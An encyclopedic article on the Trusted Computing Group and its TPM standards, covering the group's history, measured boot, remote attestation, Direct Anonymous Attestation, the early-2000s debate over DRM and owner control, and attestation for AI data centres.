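# The Trusted Computing Group: TPM standards and their role in proposals to govern AI chips

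## The Trusted Computing Group and its standards

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) is a non-profit consortium of technology companies that writes security standards for computer hardware. AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded it in April 2003. Its best-known standard describes the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that holds cryptographic keys and records which software a computer has loaded. Most new business laptops and servers contain a TPM. The TCG also writes standards for remote attestation, in which a computer sends a remote party a signed report of the software it has loaded.

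Trusted computing attracted suspicion before the TCG existed. Critics feared that companies would use it to enforce rules on a PC against its owner. Defenders replied that its designers never meant it to resist the owner. The argument matters again because some proposals to govern AI chips depend on hardware that can resist its owner.

### What a TPM does

The standard relies on cryptographic hashes, key pairs and digital signatures. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a mathematical function computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A key pair consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Working out the private key from the public one is infeasible. The holder makes a digital signature by applying the private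 key to the hash of a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that this holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

A signature proves little to people who don't know whose public key they are using to check it. A certificate addresses this with a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given person or device. The signer's key may need a certificate too, and so on up a chain. *Basic Security Concepts* (Arthur and Challener, 2015) explains that the chain ends in a key that people accept without cryptographic proof.

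Firmware, the software that a manufacturer stores in a machine's own chips, runs before the operating system and can check it, but then something has to check the firmware. This chain of checks ends at a root of trust, the hardware or first code that every later check relies on and that nothing inside the machine can check. *TCG Update for ISPAB* (Wiseman 2004), a briefing by an Intel security architect, argued for putting the root of trust in hardware because a software system cannot validate itself.

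A TPM generates and uses private keys internally, so they never need to leave it in readable form. It has little memory, so it encrypts most keys under a master key and the computer stores them on disk. The TPM also keeps a record of the software that runs as the computer starts up. Before running each piece of software, the computer hashes it, a step known as measurement, and sends the hash to the TPM, which adds it to a platform configuration register (PCR). Software can add measurements to a PCR but cannot set it to a chosen value.

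A TPM can also seal data, which means encrypting it so that the TPM will decrypt it only when the PCRs hold specified values. For example, a company might seal the key that unlocks a laptop's disk. If a thief starts the laptop with different software, the measurements will not match and the disk will stay locked.

The TPM's functions are rather passive. In a 2004 briefing, Wiseman corrected common misconceptions about the chip, explaining that it does not measure, monitor or control anything, that it cannot reset the PC or block access to memory, and that the owner can turn it off. But the same briefing advertised that an email sender could prove that nobody, "not even the PC owner", can see the private part of a key in the TPM. So from the start owners could decide whether to use the chip, but could not read everything inside it.

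Making the chip immune to physical attack was a specific "non-goal" of the TCG, according to Arthur and Challener in *History of the TPM* (2015). Challener co-chaired the group that wrote the later standard. The TCG left physical protection to manufacturers as something they could compete on. Network Computing's *Trusted Computing* (2005) similarly says that the TCG encouraged hardware protection without requiring it. Wiseman's slides list tamper resistance among the features of a TPM, which is consistent with these accounts if the slides describe typical chips.

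### From the Pentium III to the TCG

In January 1999 Intel announced that each Pentium III processor would carry a unique serial number, which it promoted as a way to make online transactions safer. Users could switch the number off, but it came back on at every restart. As CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999) recounts, three privacy groups announced a boycott on 25 January, and Intel changed the default to off the same day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel*, the serial number was part of a larger plan to establish an identity for each machine in 1999 and add further security functions from 2000, and Intel wanted the rest of the industry to take part.

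In October 1999, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft announced the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance and invited other companies to join. *Study on the Impact of Trusted Computing on Identity and Identity Management*, from the European research network FIDIS, dates the alliance's formation to January of that year, the month of the Pentium III dispute. By April 2000 the alliance had about 70 members, who had to sign non-disclosure agreements to learn more about its plans. In *Intel, MS, other names face fresh privacy row* (2000), The Register expected civil-liberties worries to flare up again. The alliance published version 1.0 of its specification in February 2001 and version 1.1b in May 2002.

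By then the alliance had outgrown its structure. It was not a formal organisation, and Wiseman conceded that it lacked transparency and a policy on intellectual property. Its steering committee had to agree unanimously, so one or two dissenters could block a decision. Jim Ward of IBM, the TCG's first chairman, told ComputerWire that this rarely happened. Members had to disclose patents relevant to the specifications but did not have to license them. The founders also wanted to move beyond the PC to servers, phones and handheld computers.

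Microsoft had a further interest in the new group because Palladium, its planned security system for Windows, needed functions that TPM 1.1 lacked and version 1.2 was to supply. A Microsoft product manager denied to ComputerWire that this was a reason for forming the group. The denial may well be true, since the organisational complaints were serious enough to justify a new group, but work on 1.2 was under way from the group's first day.

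Accounts of the TCG's size at its launch differ because they count different things. Five companies founded it. The Trusted Computing Group's own history lists 14 members at the announcement, while *New group aims to secure PCs, PDAs, cell phones* (Merritt, 2003) named 15: the five founders and ten contributors, including Nokia, Philips and Sony. The figure of about 200 is the membership of the old alliance, whose members did not transfer automatically. *Trusted Computing Group Forms* (Fisher, 2003) reported that most of them had no warning before a mass email sent at about the time of the press release, and that they had to decide whether to pay annual dues of $7,500 to $50,000.

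Thirty companies had joined by July 2003, including the graphics-chip maker Nvidia, and 69 by June 2004. The total passed 135 in June 2008, when Fujitsu (2008) announced its promotion to the top level of membership. The group now has more than 75 members, well below its peak. Mergers explain some of the fall, since Sun Microsystems and ATI, both members in 2004, are no longer separate companies.

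### Who decides

The TCG has four levels of membership. Promoters hold permanent seats on the board. Contributors pay $15,000 a year, vote in every work group, see drafts before publication and can nominate an adviser to the board. Associates pay $10,000 and vote only in "solution" work groups, which apply existing specifications to particular uses. Adopters pay $7,500, or $2,500 if they have fewer than 100 employees. They can comment on specifications and submit products for certification, but they cannot vote. Universities, government agencies and other standards bodies can take part for free, also without a vote.

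Each work group writes the specifications for one technology or type of device. Under the original rules (Trusted Computing Group, 2003), the board decided by a two-thirds majority and the work groups by simple or larger majorities. The TCG still uses supermajority voting. Members at every level must license the relevant patents to one another on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, so a patent holder may charge a fee but may not refuse a fellow member a license. Anyone can download the finished specifications for free.

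According to the Trusted Computing Group (2016), its board in May 2016 consisted of AMD, Cisco, Fujitsu, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, HP, Huawei, IBM, Infineon, Intel, Juniper, Lenovo and Microsoft, with Dell and Google as elected advisers. TCG members elect and appoint the board. Arm, whose processor designs run most of the world's phones, joined it in May 2025, and Dell now supplies the vice-president. Most of these companies make or sell computers or chips. Network Computing reported in 2005 that vendors funded the group and their employees staffed its work groups. Its editors thought the TCG should issue precise rules on acceptable uses of the TPM. The TCG condemned abuse but held that policing it was outside its charter.

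### From TPM 1.2 to TPM 2.0

Early TPMs worked but were not interchangeable, because five or six competing vendors had each built a different interface. Wiseman recalled in the Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025) that getting them to agree on one was the biggest challenge of those years. TPM 1.2, which the TCG published in November 2003 and revised for years afterwards, added a standard software interface, protection against repeated password guessing and a small permanent memory. IBM was the first to put TPMs in PCs, and by 2005, according to Arthur and Challener, it was difficult to find a commercial PC without one.

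Version 1.2 of the TPM specification required the hash function SHA-1 throughout, so no chipmaker could replace it alone. Around 2005 cryptographers published the first significant attack on SHA-1. The TCG reviewed every use of the function and concluded that the attack mostly did not apply, because the TPM usually mixes in fresh random values before hashing. Its review, *SHA-1 Uses in TPM v1.2*, identified one corner case in a signing command. But attacks only improve with time, so the TCG began work on a successor that would refer to algorithms by an identifier, which would let manufacturers replace an ageing algorithm without waiting for a new specification.

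This modest aim led to a complete redesign. The early TPM's data structures had to fit inside a single encryption with a 2,048-bit key for RSA, the standard public-key method of the time. Challener recalls counting bits with a colleague until they had about three to spare. Hashes longer than SHA-1's 20 bytes would not fit, so the designers changed how the TPM encrypts its data. With that constraint gone, they rebuilt much else. TPM 2.0 has a uniform authorisation system, in which an owner can require a password, a signature from a fingerprint reader, a particular software state or a combination of these before the TPM uses a key. It also lets an owner approve a software update in advance, whereas with TPM 1.2 administrators often had to replace keys after each authorised change.

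The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, adopted TPM 1.2 as ISO/IEC 11889 in 2009. The TCG announced TPM 2.0 in 2014, and it became ISO/IEC 11889:2015 the following year. Windows 11 brought TPM 2.0 to consumers in 2021, when Microsoft included it in the system's official hardware requirements. This also limited owners' choice in practice. The TCG had committed in 2003 to requiring owners to opt in before the TPM did anything, but a new Windows 11 PC normally arrives with the TPM switched on, and an owner who wants a supported installation needs one.

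TPM 2.0 allows algorithms to be replaced, which may become necessary because quantum computers could break RSA and the elliptic-curve methods it supports. In March 2026 the Trusted Computing Group announced version 185 of the TPM 2.0 library specification, which adds two algorithms that the US standards institute NIST selected to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM, a method for establishing shared secrets, can serve for the endorsement key, which identifies a genuine TPM. ML-DSA, a signature method, can serve for the attestation keys with which a TPM signs its reports. The TCG had to add commands as well as algorithm identifiers, because ML-DSA signs a whole message, whereas older methods sign its hash. The new commands feed long messages to the chip. A new specification does not upgrade chips already in use, and the TCG distinguishes TPMs that are ready for the new algorithms from those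 that manufacturers can upgrade later.

### Chips, firmware and Pluton

The standard specifies what a TPM must do but not how it is built. A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard. An integrated TPM is dedicated circuitry inside a larger chip. A firmware TPM is a program that runs in a protected area of the main processor. It costs less because it needs no extra part. TPMs can also be written purely in software, mainly for testing, and cloud providers offer a virtual TPM to each virtual machine on a shared server. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0* ranks these variants roughly from most secure and expensive to least, with the discrete chip at the top.

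The ranking depends on the type of attacker. A discrete chip can have strong defences, but it communicates with the processor over wires on the board, and someone with physical access can tap them or insert a device between the two. According to Trusted Computing Group documents, the TCG issued guidance to data centres against such devices, called active interposers, in November 2026. Microsoft's Pluton avoids these wires because it is a security processor that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm build into some of their own processors, and it can act as the machine's TPM. Microsoft can deliver Pluton's firmware through Windows Update, which gets repairs to users quickly but also gives Microsoft a continuing role in the root of trust of machines it did not make.

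### China's Trusted Cryptography Module

In 2007 China's cryptography regulator published a specification for a rival to the TPM, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which performs much the same functions but uses Chinese national algorithms. China regulates commercial encryption and promotes state-approved algorithms. TPM 1.2 could not accommodate them because its specification fixed the use of SHA-1 and RSA.

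TPM 2.0 can accommodate the Chinese signature method SM2, the hash function SM3 and the cipher SM4, which Arthur and Challener list among the supported algorithms. A manufacturer can therefore follow the Trusted Computing Group's standard and still build a chip around Chinese cryptography, which removes the technical reason for a separate module. Governments may still disagree over who approves the chip and whose certificates authenticate it, and those questions matter more when the machines belong to a state's own agencies. The group opposes "closed standards" as a danger to global security, without naming any country, and has run a regional forum for China since 2009.

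### Other standards and certification

The TCG has applied the same ideas to other devices. Its Opal standard covers drives that encrypt everything they store, so an owner can erase one instantly by destroying the key instead of overwriting the disk for hours or shredding it. Trusted Network Connect, later renamed Trusted Network Communications, lets a network check a computer's condition before admitting it. Other specifications adapt the TPM to phones, cars and servers, and one called DICE gives very small devices an identity without a full TPM.

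In 2005, when Network Computing asked how outsiders would verify that products met the specifications, the TCG still had no external process for doing so. It opened a certification programme for TPMs in 2009, added one for network products in 2010, and extended certification to TPM 2.0 in 2015 and later to Opal drives. The TPM programme checks that a product follows the specification and reaches a minimum level of security. The TCG does not certify the software that runs on the computer, so a certified TPM can accurately record the start-up of a malicious program.

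## How a computer proves what software it started

Remote attestation lets a remote party check which programs a computer has loaded, using a record that the TPM builds up during start-up and signs on request. The remote party would learn little by asking the computer itself, because malicious software can make a computer give false answers.

### Measured boot

When the power comes on, the processor first runs a small piece of firmware that acts as the root of trust. This code hashes the rest of the firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and only then runs that firmware. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and the bootloader does the same for the kernel, the operating system's core. In principle the chain can continue up to individual applications. The computer also keeps an event log, an ordinary file that lists the hashes in order and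 identifies the software each one came from.

Each stage measures the next before handing over control, so a malicious bootloader's hash is already in the TPM before the bootloader runs. The bootloader can then send the TPM false measurements, but it cannot remove its own hash.

A PCR holds a single value, however many measurements it receives. The TPM combines each new measurement with the existing value, an operation known as extending:

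PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

H is a hash function, and the two bars mean that the TPM joins the values end to end before hashing them. The PCRs for start-up measurements reset only when the computer restarts.

A toy version replaces H with (7 × old + new) mod 100, which multiplies the old value by 7, adds the new measurement and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the measurements 12, 30 and 5 produce the values 12, 14 and 3 in turn. The final value changes to 10 if someone alters the second program so that its measurement is 31 instead of 30, and to 53 if the last two programs load in the opposite order.

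Unlike a real hash, the toy function is easy to work backwards. An attacker who has loaded the altered program, which brings the PCR to 15, may still want it to end at 3. The attacker then needs a measurement x for which 7 × 15 + x ends in 03, and x = 98 works. With a real hash, nobody can feasibly find such a value, so software cannot cancel an earlier measurement, as Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers*. The only practical way to reach the expected result is to send the expected measurements in the expected order.

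Secure boot is different from measured boot, despite the similar name. According to Microsoft's *Secure Boot*, the firmware checks the digital signature on each piece of boot software and hands control to the operating system only if the signatures are good. Measured boot records what runs but doesn't block it. However, as the engineer Wisehart notes in *Remote Attestation* (2026), measured boot can expose malicious drivers that carry a valid signature. Many computers use both, and the measurements can then include whether secure boot was on and whose signatures it accepted.

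### One attestation, step by step

Suppose a laptop requests access to its company's network. The company's server acts as the verifier and sends the laptop a nonce, a random number it has not used before. The laptop passes the nonce to its TPM, which signs a report, called a quote, containing the nonce and a hash of the selected PCRs. The quote also contains the TPM's clock reading, a count of its resets and its firmware version, according to the field list in *TPM2 Quote*. The laptop then sends the server the quote and the event log.

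The server first checks the signature and the nonce. Without a nonce, an attacker could save a good report, install malicious software and send the old report again. The server then repeats the extend operations for every entry in the event log and checks that the results match the values the TPM signed. In the toy example, a log listing 12, 30 and 5 should produce 3. If the second program really measured 31 and an attacker edited the log to hide this, the server would calculate 3 but the TPM would have signed 10. The log can sit in an ordinary file because, if anyone changed it, the results would no longer match the signed values.

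An accurate log may still list bad software, so the server compares the entries with reference values, which are measurements of software that the company or its suppliers have approved. It then applies its policy, which might accept several firmware versions and require that secure boot was on. In the setup described in Microsoft's *Zero Trust and Windows device health*, one service checks the log, the signing key and the security settings. Microsoft's device-management service, Intune, then compares the result with the company's rules, and an access-control system grants or refuses the laptop access. This last step is essential because, as Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (May 2026) points out, attestation does nothing for security if the verifier only stores the results and nobody looks at them.

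In 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, published a common vocabulary for such systems in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. In its terms, the laptop is the attester and its report is evidence. The verifier judges the evidence and produces an attestation result. The relying party, here the network equipment, acts on that result. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's hardware, and a reference value provider supplies the approved measurements. The verifier and the relying party each follow policies set by their owners. One organisation can play several of these roles.

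The attestation result can reach a relying party in two ways. In the "passport model", the attester gets the result from the verifier and can present it to several relying parties. In the "background-check model", the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves the verifier repeated work, but the result may be out of date when the attester presents it.

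A fresh report can contain old measurements. The nonce proves that the TPM signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce, but a laptop that has run for three weeks will report measurements from three weeks ago. The same limit applies if the attester dates the report with a signed timestamp, which requires a trustworthy clock, or with an identifier that a central service broadcasts at intervals.

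In one example from Birkholz and colleagues, a manufacturer ships devices with an encrypted machine-learning model and releases the decryption key only to devices that pass attestation. The manufacturer wants to hide the model from adversaries, "potentially the customer themselves".

### How the verifier knows the TPM is genuine

Anyone could write a program that signs false PCR values, so the verifier needs evidence that the signing key belongs to a real TPM. The endorsement key, which the manufacturer installs or certifies at the factory, provides that evidence. As Wisehart explains, this key normally decrypts rather than signs, so the TPM creates a separate attestation key to sign its reports. The attestation key signs only data that the TPM itself has produced, so the owner can't write a false quote and get the TPM to sign it.

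The verifier still has to check that the two keys belong to the same TPM. It encrypts a secret, together with the name of the attestation key, using the public half of the endorsement key, and sends the result to the computer. Only the TPM with the matching private key can decrypt it, and that TPM releases the secret only if it also holds the named attestation key. If the computer returns the correct secret, the verifier knows that both keys are in the same genuine TPM. It can then accept quotes signed by that attestation key without repeating the exchange.

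Each TPM's endorsement key is unique, so it acts as a permanent serial number. Any two websites that saw the same key could tell that they had the same visitor, which was the objection to the serial number in Intel's Pentium III. Giving every TPM an identical key would restore anonymity, but then one stolen key would let any number of fake TPMs pass as real. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes the two methods that the TCG adopted instead.

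The first relies on a privacy certification authority, a third party that has a list of the endorsement keys of all valid TPMs. The TPM creates a new attestation key and proves to the authority that the key comes from a listed TPM. The authority then certifies the new key, and the verifier sees only this certificate. If someone publishes a stolen endorsement key, the authority can remove it from the list. But the authority has to be available for every transaction while being as secure as an authority that normally works offline. If it shares its records with a verifier, or they leak to one, the verifier can identify the TPM.

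The second method, Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), does not involve the authority in everyday transactions. Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published it in 2004, and the TCG included it in TPM 1.2. The TPM generates a secret number f, and an issuer signs f without learning it. The TPM can then prove to any verifier that it holds a signed secret without revealing the secret or the signature.

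Proofs of this kind are called zero-knowledge proofs, and Camenisch starts from a simple one by Claus Schnorr. Someone who knows a secret x publishes y = g^x, using arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly recover x from y. To prove knowledge of x, the prover picks a random number r and sends t = g^r. The verifier replies with a random number c, and the prover answers with s = r − cx. The verifier then checks that t = g^s × y^c, which holds because the x terms cancel. The random r keeps x hidden in the answer, and someone who did not know x could answer correctly only by guessing c in advance. DAA combines several proofs of this type.

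The TPM must also reveal the value N = ζ^f, where ζ is a public base and f is the TPM's secret key, and prove that it calculated N correctly. If the TPM picks a new ζ every time, N changes too and nobody can link two sessions. If ζ depends on the verifier's name, a verifier sees the same N each time a TPM returns and can recognise it, but two verifiers cannot match their records. If someone publishes a stolen f, verifiers can calculate ζ^f and reject any TPM that presents it. They can also reject an N that turns up suspiciously often.

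TPMs are slow, so the computer does much of the calculation for DAA. A compromised computer cannot complete a proof without the TPM, but it can destroy the user's anonymity by adding an identifier to every message. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, also showed how corrupt administrators could exploit the division of labour to violate privacy. According to Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, in *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability*, existing security models could pass an insecure protocol as secure. They call DAA one of the few complex protocols from recent cryptographic theory to reach real products. But the Trusted Computing Group made the elliptic-curve form of DAA optional for PC makers in version 1.05 of its *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0*, according to the change history in a 2025 draft.

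In DICE, the TCG's standard for very small devices, the manufacturer builds a secret into the chip. At each start, either the hardware or code that nobody can change hashes the first replaceable program, combines the hash with the secret and derives the device's keys from the result. It then blocks access to the secret until the next restart. If someone alters the first program, the device derives different keys and can no longer sign with the old ones. Each program can repeat the procedure for the next, so that the keys depend on what the device has loaded.

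### What a valid report proves

A valid report identifies the code that a computer loaded, provided that nobody has extracted the TPM's keys or interfered with the measurements sent to it. The report is weaker evidence of which computer loaded the code. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) explains that the manufacturer's certificate shows only that the report came from some genuine TPM. Malware on one machine can pass the verifier's request to another machine, whose TPM then accurately reports good software.

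Parno considered whether a verifier could rule this out by timing the reply, since a signal takes time to reach a distant machine. But TPMs at the time needed half a second or more to sign, and light could circle the earth about four times while an average TPM produced a signature. A report therefore does not show where a machine is. Someone has to record which TPM is in which machine, and the record is only as reliable as the person or company that keeps it.

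The report also doesn't cover what happened after start-up. An attacker who breaks into a running program through a bug leaves the PCRs unchanged. The measurements cannot detect a change that someone makes and undoes between two measurements, according to Fisher, McCune and Andrews (2011) in *Trust and Trusted Computing Platforms*. Restarting the machine helps, because altered start-up software will show up in the new measurements. But a flaw in approved software will remain after the restart, and the software's hash will still match the approved one.

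The approved software may never have been safe. A hash identifies a program but carries no information about how it behaves. An ordinary PC runs so much code that nobody can establish that all of it is secure, and a chain that starts at power-on has to include all of it. Fisher and colleagues put the number of measurements in the hundreds or thousands, and one unmeasured program or configuration file breaks the chain.

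Late launch shortens the chain of measurements by letting the verifier disregard most of what ran before it. A special processor instruction puts the processor into a known state while the computer is running, shields a region of memory from other devices, and sends the TPM the hash of the code that will run there. Fewer than ten measurements are then enough on AMD and Intel processors. Flicker, a research system from Carnegie Mellon University, used late launch to run small security-sensitive programs in isolation and attest to them alone. Microsoft's Secure Launch uses it in Windows to reduce the impact of bugs in early firmware.

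In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble proposed that computers stop reporting hashes to the verifier. They argued that a verifier cares about what a system does, such as whether it keeps programs separate from one another, and not about its exact version. A content provider cannot examine every operating system at every patch level, so it will approve a few popular configurations and reject the rest, which could shut out Linux or OpenOffice even where they are just as secure. An attacker can also use exact hashes to work out which weaknesses to try. In property-based attestation, a trusted third party certifies that certain configurations have a property, and the computer then proves that it has the property without revealing its configuration.

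*A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) turned the proposal into a concrete protocol. Someone still has to work out whether a configuration has the property, which is harder than the cryptography. Sadeghi and Stüble themselves thought this difficult, "if not impossible", in practice. The scheme protects privacy and competition, but the certifier has to make this judgement instead of the verifier.

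The TCG came to a similar conclusion about AI data centres in its May 2026 article. It argues that a software hash means little to a customer until it is tied to something real, such as an audit. No customer can audit everything, so one trusted audit could serve all of a vendor's customers. Alternatively, operators could publish the programs they run and list them in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed. The log stops an operator from secretly deploying a malicious version and hiding it later, which matters if a government might compel the operator to do so, but it does not ensure that anyone reads the code.

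The same article recommends confidential computing, which runs a customer's work in a trusted execution environment (TEE). This is a protected area of the processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. Customers have to trust less code, because the operator's operating system is outside the protected area. AI work also passes through accelerator chips, so they need this protection too. The TCG concedes that a malicious host may still infer secrets from side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing. It adds that some customers will also want audits of the defences against this.

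### Why companies attest their own machines

By 2010 computers contained an estimated 250 million TPMs, but owners had activated fewer than one per cent of them, according to figures that Fisher and colleagues cite. They blame mainly a lack of software. Few developers had the skills to build a complete chain of measurements, any update could break it, and users wanted finished products such as disk encryption. Windows 11 has since made TPMs normal in consumer PCs, but websites still don't usually ask a visitor's PC to attest its whole software stack.

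Attestation between strangers has problems that TPMs alone do not solve. The verifier would need reference values for countless combinations of hardware and software, and would turn away honest users whenever its list was out of date. The user would reveal a lot about the computer for little obvious benefit. The verifier also cannot tell who has physical access to the computer. Birkholz and colleagues note that an organisation may trust a device on its own premises but not the same device in someone else's hands. Attestation between strangers works better when the device is simple. FIDO security keys, which people use to log in to websites, can attest to their model, and a website has only a limited number of models to recognise.

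A company checking its own machines avoids most of these difficulties. It chooses the hardware, can record each endorsement key on delivery, approves the software and knows when updates are due. It wants to link each report to a particular machine, so it does not need DAA. If a machine fails the check, the company can withhold the certificates that the machine needs to communicate with the rest of the network. Microsoft's *HealthAttestation CSP* describes how administrators can use Windows start-up records to check whether staff computers comply with company rules.

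Cloud providers do the same for their servers. According to Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, a server in its Azure cloud must pass attestation before it may handle customers' data. Among other things, attestation checks whether secure boot is on with the right keys, whether debugging tools are off, and which drivers the server will accept. If a server fails, Azure cuts off its communications, and it can rejoin only after staff have investigated and repaired the fault.

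This is hard even within one company. Wisehart calls measuring the whole start-up process on every machine "a tremendous undertaking", because it affects how the company builds and distributes its firmware and operating systems. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one faulty attestation signal can condemn AI hardware worth millions of dollars. An AI supercomputer has almost no spare capacity, so widespread failures could leave the entire machine idle.

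A cloud operator controls the supply chain and the software, and the customer sees little of either. The TCG suggests showing customers that the device comes from a trusted vendor, that its serial number matches, and that it runs the intended software version. Customers can check the vendor's certificates themselves. This is most reassuring when the vendor and the operator are separate companies, since both would have to collude to deceive the customer. But cloud providers increasingly make their own chips, in which case the same company certifies and operates the hardware.

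## Enforcing rules against a computer's owner

A company that uses attestation on its own laptops is checking its own machines against its own rules. The dispute over trusted computing in the early 2000s was about whether outsiders, such as film studios or software companies, could set rules for a PC that someone else had bought. Critics and defenders disagreed about whether a computer should enforce such rules against its owner, and whether a TPM was capable of doing so.

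### Copy protection and Palladium

Digital rights management (DRM) uses technology to limit what a buyer can do with digital content or software, such as by letting a film play for only two days. The seller usually encrypts the file and gives the key only to a player program that enforces the limits. This protection is weak on an ordinary PC, because the owner can alter the player, run it inside a simulated computer or copy the decrypted file from memory.

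Attestation could close this gap. *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), by the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, gives the example of Disney sending a film to a PC. Disney's server would first request proof that the PC was running an approved player, shielded from other programs. The server would then send the film with a key that the PC could use only while that software stayed in place. Anderson pointed out that Disney could limit its approval to players whose makers agreed to its conditions, such as a dollar for every viewing.

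A TPM could not do all this alone. Microsoft's more ambitious Palladium project, later renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB), combined new hardware with new parts of Windows. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, described its four features in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003). Memory curtaining would stop programs, and even the operating system, from reading one another's protected memory. Secure input and output would protect the path from the keyboard to a program and from the program to the screen. These two features required changes to processors and other chips, while a TPM could supply the other two, sealed storage and remote attestation.

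Schoen considered attestation essential to DRM. The other features stop people from copying a film out of an approved player, but only attestation lets the seller refuse to send the film to an unapproved one. He also explained that, despite a common fear, NGSCB would not have blocked any particular program from running on a PC. It was designed to isolate programs from one another, so it did not need to block harmful ones.

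### The case against trusted computing

Anderson argues that control of the PC would pass from its owner to whoever wrote the software, because each application would get its rules from a server that its vendor controlled. An owner who altered an application would lose access to the files and services that depended on it.

Control over files would then make it harder for customers to switch software. Anderson imagined a law firm that wants to replace Microsoft Office with a free rival. The firm would normally install the new program, train its staff and convert its files. If a thousand clients had sent it protected documents, it would also need a signed permission from each of them. Anderson cited economists who concluded that a software company is worth roughly what it would cost all its customers to switch to competitors. A company that dominates its market therefore has a strong reason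 to raise that cost.

The same functions could support censorship. A music player might use a blacklist to find pirated songs and delete them on instruction. Anderson expected the police to get an order against a child-abuse image next, then a litigant to get one against a libellous document, and eventually governments to use blacklists against their critics. He accepted that owners could switch trusted computing off, but they would then lose the keys to their files, and he thought doing without it might be intolerable by 2008.

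Attestation fairly directly gives sellers control over protected films. Lock-in also requires a vendor with enough market power to impose it and competition authorities that fail to stop it. Remote deletion requires software companies to build the function into their programs, and Schoen stressed that it was not part of NGSCB. However, attestation would make such a function much harder to escape, because a server could reject any program from which the owner had removed it.

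Richard Stallman, the founder of the Free Software Foundation, argued in his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* that the technology would make computers obey media and software companies instead of their users. His foundation called it "treacherous computing". Free software gives users the right to change a program, but that right is worth much less if other computers will communicate only with the unchanged version. Stallman thought no company should have this power over someone else's computer, whether or not Microsoft would abuse it.

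According to Anderson, Roger Needham, who ran Microsoft's research in Europe, took the milder view that some devices ought to constrain their users. A car's odometer, for example, should be hard for an owner to wind back before selling the car. This restriction benefits both buyers and honest sellers, because buyers can believe the sellers' mileage figures.

### IBM's David Safford replies

Safford (2002) answered an earlier version of Anderson's FAQ in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*. TCPA was the TCG's predecessor. Safford worked at IBM Research but wrote in a personal capacity, and he defended only the chip, not Palladium or DRM. He thought DRM was stupid because it could never work and it took away consumers' existing rights. But he compared condemning the chip for supporting DRM to banning encryption because terrorists can use it.

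Anderson had written that the chip took control when a PC started and checked for pirated software. Safford replied, as Wiseman would in 2004, that the chip was passive and that the owner could disable it. It contained no list of approved hardware or revoked serial numbers, and owners of IBM's version could unplug it. IBM had never recorded its chips' endorsement keys, because no customer had asked it to. A remote party therefore could not confirm that a report came from a genuine IBM chip.

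Safford's main argument was that the chip's weakness against attack by its owner was evidence that nobody had intended it for DRM. The alliance had designed it to protect the user's data from outsiders, mainly malicious software, and not to resist the owner. DRM needs much stronger physical protection because the seller does not trust the owner.

Anderson's FAQ of August 2003 called the chip a "passive monitoring component", but presented this as a change in the design, with Microsoft's security kernel now checking the approved lists. Safford was right about what the chip did, but this does not answer the objection about control, because a chip that blocks nothing can still produce the evidence that lets a distant server refuse service.

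### Owner override

Schoen's criticism allowed for most of Safford's corrections. Some banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, but customers could set another browser to identify itself as Microsoft's. Attestation would let the bank detect this. A customer could still decline to send a report, but would then lose access to the account. In *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, Schoen (2004) therefore argued that a switch gives the owner only a narrow kind of control, much as the owner of a car that resisted modification would not fully control it.

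He worried most that attestation separates trust in a device from trust in its owner. It lets a company check what software a customer is running, where before the company had to take the customer's word for it. This can reduce competition even if nobody intends it to. The developers of Samba, a free file server, made it work with Windows by studying Microsoft's network protocol, without Microsoft's help. If Windows machines required attestation, Samba would work only if Microsoft or its customers approved it, and they would have little reason to pay for that.

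Schoen's remedy, "owner override", would let an owner who is physically present at the computer make the TPM sign a false report. Owners could then hide changes they made deliberately, while attestation would still detect changes they did not know about. Suppose a game company uses attestation to check its players' software. If a virus alters the game on someone's PC, the report still reveals the change, because the virus cannot use the override. A player who alters the game to see through walls can use the override to report the original version.

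Schoen accepted that loss. He also accepted that owner override would rule out some distributed computing in which people send work to computers whose owners they do not trust. Companies could still control their employees' PCs because, as the owners, they would hold the override password. TCG members raised a harder case, in which one company promises by contract to protect another's secrets. An override would let the first company break that promise unnoticed. Schoen suggested that such companies could arrange in advance to trust particular machines, in a way that a mass-market software company could not extend to the public, but he had not worked out a mechanism.

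The TCG addressed coercion through a set of principles. In the draft that Schoen reviewed, it conceded that the technology might "significantly alter the balance of power" in favour of those who own data. It condemned forcing people to use a TPM except where appropriate, such as for a bank that might go bankrupt without attestation. Schoen replied that no bank required attestation and that banks were staying solvent. The principles also had no means of enforcement.

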